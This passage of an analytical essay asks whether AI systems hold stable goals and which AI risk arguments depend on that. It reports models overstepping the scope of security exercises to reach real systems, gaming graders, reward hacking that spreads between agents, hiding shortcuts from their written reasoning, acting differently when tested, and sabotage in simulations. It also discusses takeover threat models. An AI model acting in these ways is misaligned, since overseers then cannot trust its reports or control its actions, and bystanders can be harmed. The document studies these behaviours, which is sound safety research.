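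This matters when someone predicts the effect of a change, but not for the description claim, which requires only that the system's choices fit a utility function. Anyone who predicts that an agent with better information will pursue the same goal more effectively assumes that new beliefs won't change its goal. An evaluator can test this assumption in a language-model agent by correcting one fact in the prompt and checking whether the agent's choices change only where that fact is relevant.

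## What developers and evaluators report about deployed systems

Researchers can look inside a network only if they have its parameters, so most published work on planning and represented goals uses small or old models. Public evidence about the models people use in 2026 comes largely from the companies that build them and the few outside evaluators given access. Their reports cover failures and risks more than goals, but the findings bear on whether a current model has stable goals of its own or only those its users give it.

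### Long tasks and whose goal they serve

METR compares AI agents with skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

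The 27 hours are human working time, and a model may finish much sooner. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work, it needs about a 97.5% chance of getting through each hour's worth to complete half of 27-hour tasks. An agent that often lost track of its task couldn't do this. So within a single task of this kind, an observer can predict much of what the agent does by assuming that it pursues the result the user asked for.

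Success on a checkable task doesn't show exactly what result the agent was pursuing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is assessed holistically than when it is scored automatically. An agent that passes the automatic check but neglects the rest of the job may lack skill, or it may be trying only to pass the check.

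In all these tasks the goal comes from the prompt. A model with a goal across conversations would promote the same outcome whatever its users asked for. Suppose one user asks an agent to write the case for a new airport and another asks for the case against. An agent with only assigned goals would do both jobs equally well, while one with a goal of stopping the airport would write the second case better or leave gaps in the first. If the two runs share no memory or instructions, this bias has to come from the network's parameters. The writing contests, in which models wrote no better essays for prizes they preferred, were a small test of this kind.

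A long task is poor evidence of such a goal, because an agent of either kind might take every step that serves its single assignment. Many short conversations with users who want opposite things would be more informative. Memory files complicate the comparison. If an agent writes a note about an unfinished project and reads it the next day, its goal lasts from one session to the next, but a user can remove the goal by deleting the file.

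### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that its model Claude Opus 4 did not have "consistent, coherent dangerous goals" (Anthropic, 2025). "Coherent" here seems to mean that a goal stays the same across situations, a looser requirement than fitting a utility function. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the company's models had no such goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. In April, Anthropic took the same view of Claude Mythos Preview's goals, but reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. These judgements cover only dangerous goals, so they don't rule out lasting but harmless ones.

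The main categories in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only with certain inputs. A harmful goal that persisted across conversations would most naturally count as pervasive. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it hasn't found.

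That judgement covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, as of mid-July. It also matters for ordinary users, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and the public Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same language model in their system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model (Anthropic, 2026). In that card, Anthropic rated the alignment risk as "very low" in June. By August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

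Anthropic gives four reasons to think that undiscovered pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models showed no sign of it. Models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to spot. The current models' training probably wouldn't have produced it, and alignment tests didn't reveal it in them. Anthropic concludes from each reason separately that such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The reasons support a stronger conclusion in combination only if they don't all fail together, and several of them assume that a misaligned model couldn't hide what it was doing.

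Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability of hidden misalignment, and each of four reassuring observations divides the odds by five. If the observations are independent, the probability falls to 0.04%. But if there is one chance in ten that a misaligned model could hide well enough to produce all four anyway, the probability falls only to about 2.5%. These figures are illustrative, but the first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

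### METR's reasons for agreeing

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

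METR's agreement about risk therefore does not mean it agrees that the models lack goals of their own. A model with limited capabilities is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whether or not it has a harmful goal. Reassurance based on limited capabilities goes out of date quickly, since Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

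### Going too far with an assigned task

In most of the serious failures that developers have described, an agent pushed an assigned goal too far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models kept to the assigned exercise, although the systems they entered were real.

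The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This test involved no such misconfiguration, and the institute deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all these exercises, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's general releases, so the public versions might have behaved differently.

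In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had earlier given Congress a more reassuring explanation in a letter that it later walked back. The letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), attributed incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

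The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems in the first four cases, but not in the institute's test, where the internet access was intentional. Still, explaining these incidents doesn't require assuming that any model had a goal of its own. Every run of the institute's test had the same assignment, so a model pursuing only the assigned goal of finding the data might have behaved in much the same way. A utility function that fits this behaviour would assign a high value to the data and too small a penalty to harming bystanders. The other 34 runs don't show how small the penalty is, because the model may have passed up chances to overstep or had none.

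Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It evidently sees reward as part of the problem, which fits the selection claim.

Google found a related fault in Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Like other reward hacking, this doesn't by itself show that the model is a reward-seeker. The attempts' rarity is some evidence against a general drive for reward, unless the model tried only when it expected to succeed.

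Part of the alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concerns cheating, overreach and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). A model without these faults could still have an aim of its own, such as favouring one company's products whenever a user asks for advice.

Some simulations have produced behaviour that excessive zeal for a task doesn't explain. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that covertly worked against their assigned tasks in high-stakes scenarios, in one case to influence later outcomes. A model with a goal that persisted across conversations might act this way within one of them. But the scenario may instead have suggested a persona that behaves this way, as with InstrumentalEval's prompts. Finding the same aim in many unrelated scenarios would be better evidence of a stable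 goal.

### Gaps in the public evidence

Reports on real systems can establish that a model sometimes behaves badly, but they are much weaker evidence that it has no hidden goal, partly because developers choose what to look for. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training, and found no other case as serious. The search began with signs of internet access, so it is good evidence about break-ins but not about behaviour that leaves no such signs, such as subtly slanting advice.

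Even well-chosen tests can miss rare behaviour. If 1,000 independent tests find no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 cases in a million tasks. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as it later found in the security exercises.

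Companies also withhold some of what they know. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

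Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that Anthropic's account may omit the worst information. But Anthropic published some damaging admissions, including that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. A company that wanted only to look good would probably have left that out.

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete as well. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Reasoning that never mentions an aim is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that aim, especially if training has penalised mentioning it.

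A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A model that was hiding its real goals would have a reason to behave well, but Gemini models that recognised a test sometimes acted less safely. In one case, a model concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it should pass. Removing phrases that described the model as powerful or its environment as a sandbox reduced sabotage. Behaviour that depends so much on wording looks more like role-play than the pursuit of a stable goal.

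Studying ordinary conversations would avoid some of these problems, because users rarely set out to test a model's goals. A developer could look for pairs of users who asked for similar work with opposite aims, as in the airport example, and check whether the model consistently served one side better. Outside researchers could run the same comparison with invented users, but only developers have the real conversations.

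## Which risks each kind of description can address

Some of the main arguments about AI risk apply only to systems with lasting goals of their own, while others apply to systems with no goals at all.

| Risk | Property the argument needs | Systems for which that property has support |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a system pursuing a long-range outcome | A goal that stays the same across situations and reaches far into the future | No system clearly. AlphaZero's goal is stable but ends with the game, and language-model agents pursue assigned goals through long tasks |
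| Exploitation of a flawed reward | Training that strongly favours whatever scores well, with or without an inner goal | Game-playing agents, and language models and agents trained with RL |
| Harmful characters | Narrow training that changes a model's conduct in general | Post-trained models, and base models after further training |
| Accidents | Errors that vary from run to run, where a single error is costly | Language models and language-model agents, especially on hard tasks |
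| Harms from groups of systems | Bad behaviour that spreads between systems that see each other's work | Language-model agents, with large differences between models |

The last column concerns only the property in the middle column. Whether a system could cause the harm also depends on its abilities, its access to the world and the people who use it.

### Takeover

A takeover requires a system that wants some outcome far in the future and keeps wanting it across situations. The power-seeking theorems describe what follows from such a goal, but don't show that any system has one. Desires alone aren't enough, because a system that only wanted to act on impulse and never plan ahead could fully satisfy that desire without gaining any power.

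Stability across situations matters because developers run many copies of one model. If ten thousand copies work for different users and each pursues only its own assignment, their plans have little in common. But copies that all pursue the same distant outcome can each contribute to it without communicating with the others.

The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that AIs need to pursue some targets robustly to do well on long tasks. But those targets needn't be the outcomes that selection favoured, as in Hubinger and colleagues' comparison with evolution.

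Current agents succeed at day-long tasks, which supports the essay's claim within a single task, where the target can come from the prompt. This is only partly reassuring, because a user can assign a goal with no natural end, such as raising a company's market share every year. If the agent keeps this instruction in a memory file, it may have a reason to stop anyone from deleting the file.

Even a long-range goal wouldn't make disaster inevitable. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Gallow finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but thinks calling existential catastrophe the "default option" is a vast overstatement.

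### Flawed rewards

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints and rewards it for each one it closes. Answering a complaint properly takes ten minutes, while closing it unread takes one. An agent that closes everything unread earns ten times as much reward per hour, so training will favour this behaviour if the agent tries it. This prediction relies only on the selection claim, so it holds even if the agent doesn't represent the reward or want anything. Before training begins, a developer can use the theory of MDPs to work out which policy the reward favours. The agent may never find that policy, but the calculation still reveals the fault in the reward.

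Selection alone usually can't explain reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that computes its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, where tampering is feasible, the best strategy for maximising reward is to tamper and then protect oneself so that the reward keeps coming. The proof describes a perfect reward maximiser, so it is weak evidence about a trained model unless that model is a reward-seeker, or happened to try tampering in training and earned reward for it.

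### Harmful characters

The insecure-code experiments behind the persona view began with *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which gave that name to the way training on one narrow, bad task can make a model behave badly in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions, but after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws, it gave them 20% of the time. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

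The training data doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the results without that instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Training a base model on insecure code also led to misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training.

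Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", unlike goal misgeneralisation. The models don't seem to promote any particular outcome, so looking for a hidden utility function would be a poor way to predict what they will say. Asking what a malicious character would say works better, but it is imperfect because models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, and most of GPT-4o's answers remained acceptable.

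The effect also varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might use this to decide which questions to check first.

### Accidents

The talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* separates accidents from misuse, systemic risks and "optimized misalignment". In an accident, people give an AI power over something important and the AI unintentionally causes a bad outcome. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step has a 9.5% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. This calculation requires the frequency of errors, which the variance share doesn't measure.

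Expected utility is still useful to the person deciding whether to use the agent, even if the agent itself isn't described as maximising anything. If the agent saves $50 per task but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss on each task, the expected loss is $100 per task, so using it loses money on average.

### Groups of agents

Harm can also come from the way agents influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but agents could report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

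When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68.

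Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, and that a teammate's code also shows a method that works. The effect of the labels fits the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the method matters too.

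Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The experimenter instructed one agent in each network to cheat. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

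None of this requires the agents to share a goal or plan together. The model's parameters were the same in the lone and team conditions, so a goal fixed in the parameters can't by itself explain the difference. A utility function could fit both conditions if it included what the record showed, but an evaluator who tested only lone agents would have no data for learning that part.

The habit of cheating depended heavily on context. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

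The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

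### The case for studying goal-directed systems

Stable long-range goals are essential only to the takeover argument, yet goal-directed systems have dominated the theory. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, defends this focus by arguing that people want AI to achieve goals for them, that they fear systems with bad goals, and that stopping such systems is also a goal. She concludes that researchers need a mathematical theory of goal pursuit. She treats the coherence theorems as moderate evidence that expected utility belongs in that theory, and puts more weight on the success of the fields that use it, such as control theory and game theory. On this view, critics who find fault with an axiom should also show where those fields go wrong and offer something better.

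Sceptics answer that fearing bad goals is a reason to study them, but not evidence that future systems will have them. They add that people control institutions through checks and balances, social norms and vague mission statements, without giving them a precise objective. The sceptics admit that they don't yet have an alternative theory.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses of expected utility. A researcher can use it to describe a particular system, and experiments can then show that the description is wrong. A researcher can also use it as a limiting case, like a frictionless surface in physics, to work out what a system would do if it pursued a goal or reward perfectly. An engineer can use it as a design standard, building a system that calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest. Kosoy's argument is a good defence of the limiting case and explains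 why an engineer might want the design standard. It doesn't show that one utility function describes a language model, whose weaker preferences can reverse with the type of document it is writing.

A limiting case helps with forecasting only if real systems move towards it. Economic pressure is one reason to think they will. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading companies are increasingly trying to build general agents that plan and act on their own. The risk of catastrophe may limit this pressure, since an agent that might cause one is worth less to its owner too. But owners may underestimate that risk, or accept it because they fear losing to a competitor.

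Customers pay for agents that achieve what they ask, and gain nothing from an agent with aims of its own. This commercial pressure makes it more likely that agents will be given long-term goals, and it encourages developers to train agents heavily on rewards that may be flawed. It is weaker evidence that agents will develop hidden goals.

### Services and bounded tasks

Some researchers would prefer to build capable systems to which the takeover argument doesn't apply. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, such as translation, design and the development of further services. Agents would be one kind of product among many. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about the world and still only translate the documents it is given.

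Drexler points out that a very simple agent can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that a group of agents that each satisfy them needn't maximise any single utility function. For example, if one service negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, each has a clear goal, but the pair has no preferred price.

Services that lack long-range goals separately can have them when combined. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* describes a planner that works for an hour to produce a plan, and an executor that spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the step after that. Neither optimises over the long term, but if the instructions preserve the same aim from hour to hour, an observer who treats the whole arrangement as one system may see a long-range goal. Services can also influence each other badly, as Vaid's teams did even though every agent had a narrow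 task. Drexler acknowledges in his report that researchers need to study how to avoid emergent agent-like behaviour.

In *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review written four years after the report, Drexler says he had expected specialised systems, whereas one general language model now provides many services. He still sees no persuasive case for building powerful unitary agents, but thinks people are likely to build them anyway. He also warns that a model able to play many characters could enact a dangerous agent, whether or not it had goals before. Critics add that a general agent obviously appeals to anyone who wants it to earn money with little supervision.

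### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues propose a different design called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, and other code decides what to do with the estimates. LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. In decision-theoretic terms, the predictor would have probabilities but no utility function.

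Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to remove two sources of unintended goals, the first of which is imitation of people. Before training, a program would rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what. The predictor would then learn that a certain author wrote "AIs deserve power", and would have to explain why, instead of learning to write such sentences itself.

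The other source is reward for the effects of predictions. Training would be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours a predictor because of what happened after someone used its predictions. For example, if a predictor forecast that a bank would fail, and the bank failed because customers saw the forecast and withdrew their money, training would not reward the predictor for making its forecast come true.

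Before each answer is released, a guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without it, and withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold. Suppose the predicted probability of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.5% without it. The difference in natural log-odds is about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. People choose the threshold and can read it in the code, so the judgement about acceptable harm doesn't have to come from the predictor.

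Because the predictor also supplies the guardrail's estimates, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, assuming that these patterns of error are rare before training and that training doesn't push towards them. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required ten independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all ten occurring together would be one in ten billion. Errors with a common cause would occur together much more often. The proof also defines safety relative to what the training data support, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

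The paper states what the rewriting program must do but doesn't provide a finished one, so its argument applies to a design, not to any current language model. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that a successful version would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

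That last objection is strongest once someone builds an agent around the predictor. As with other predictors, a short program that chose actions by their predicted results would turn the whole system into a maximiser. The guardrail might block harmful actions, but only if the builder keeps it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is currently researching agentic extensions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

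### Agents with written goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, accept that people will build agents but argue that language-model agents are comparatively safe. Such an agent stores its goals and plans as text, and observers can predict it much as they predict a person, from what it seems to want and believe. The argument doesn't require the agent to have real desires or beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three problems: rewards that fail to capture what developers want, goals that generalise wrongly, and systems that nobody can interpret. For example, agents trained on the video game CoinRun had to learn their goal from rewards, whereas a user can tell a language-model agent to get the coin.

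The argument depends on the written goal being the main influence on what the agent does. That was more plausible in 2023, before developers used so much RL on long tasks. GPT-OSS-20B tends to collect a useless key, which shows that a model can respond to something besides its stated goal. Training can also teach a model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. The written goal is still useful evidence, but an evaluator has to test whether the agent follows it.

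Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest a safeguard in which an agent acts only if, say, ten instances of the model recommend the same plan. This should work well against accidents, because ten copies would seldom make the same random slip. It would do much less against a fault that all ten acquired in training. Vaid's results also suggest that the copies should not see each other's answers before answering. A reader of the online version of their paper noted that an earlier proposal for safe AI had included burdensome defences against attacks on the underlying model, and asked why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hadn't discussed this.

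The claim is also limited to catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI, as Kirk-Giannini explains in a reply to a critic named Yum. An agent that faithfully follows written goals would also follow those of a malicious user.

### Effects of the description on the system

Treating a system as though it had goals can be a sensible precaution even when it has none. The physicist Leo Szilard is said to have told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. One sceptic about agency uses this example to point out that the way people describe AI, unlike the way they describe uranium, can affect how it behaves, because the description can influence both the people who build it and the text it learns from.

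Developers who think of every capable system as a maximiser may put less effort into building services or predictors, and may train their models towards a single objective because that is what the theory describes. They would then be using a limiting case as a design standard without anyone having argued for it. But commercial demand for agents would exist without the theory, so the theory's influence is hard to judge.

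The effect through training text is more speculative. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so doesn't help with any task a user has set. Text about AI might have a similar effect. Experiments on emergent misalignment make this more plausible, but they used examples of bad behaviour by an assistant, not essays about decision theory.

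A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on documents that differ only in how they describe AI agents, give every copy the same post-training, and compare how the copies behave when a task gives them a reason to resist shutdown.
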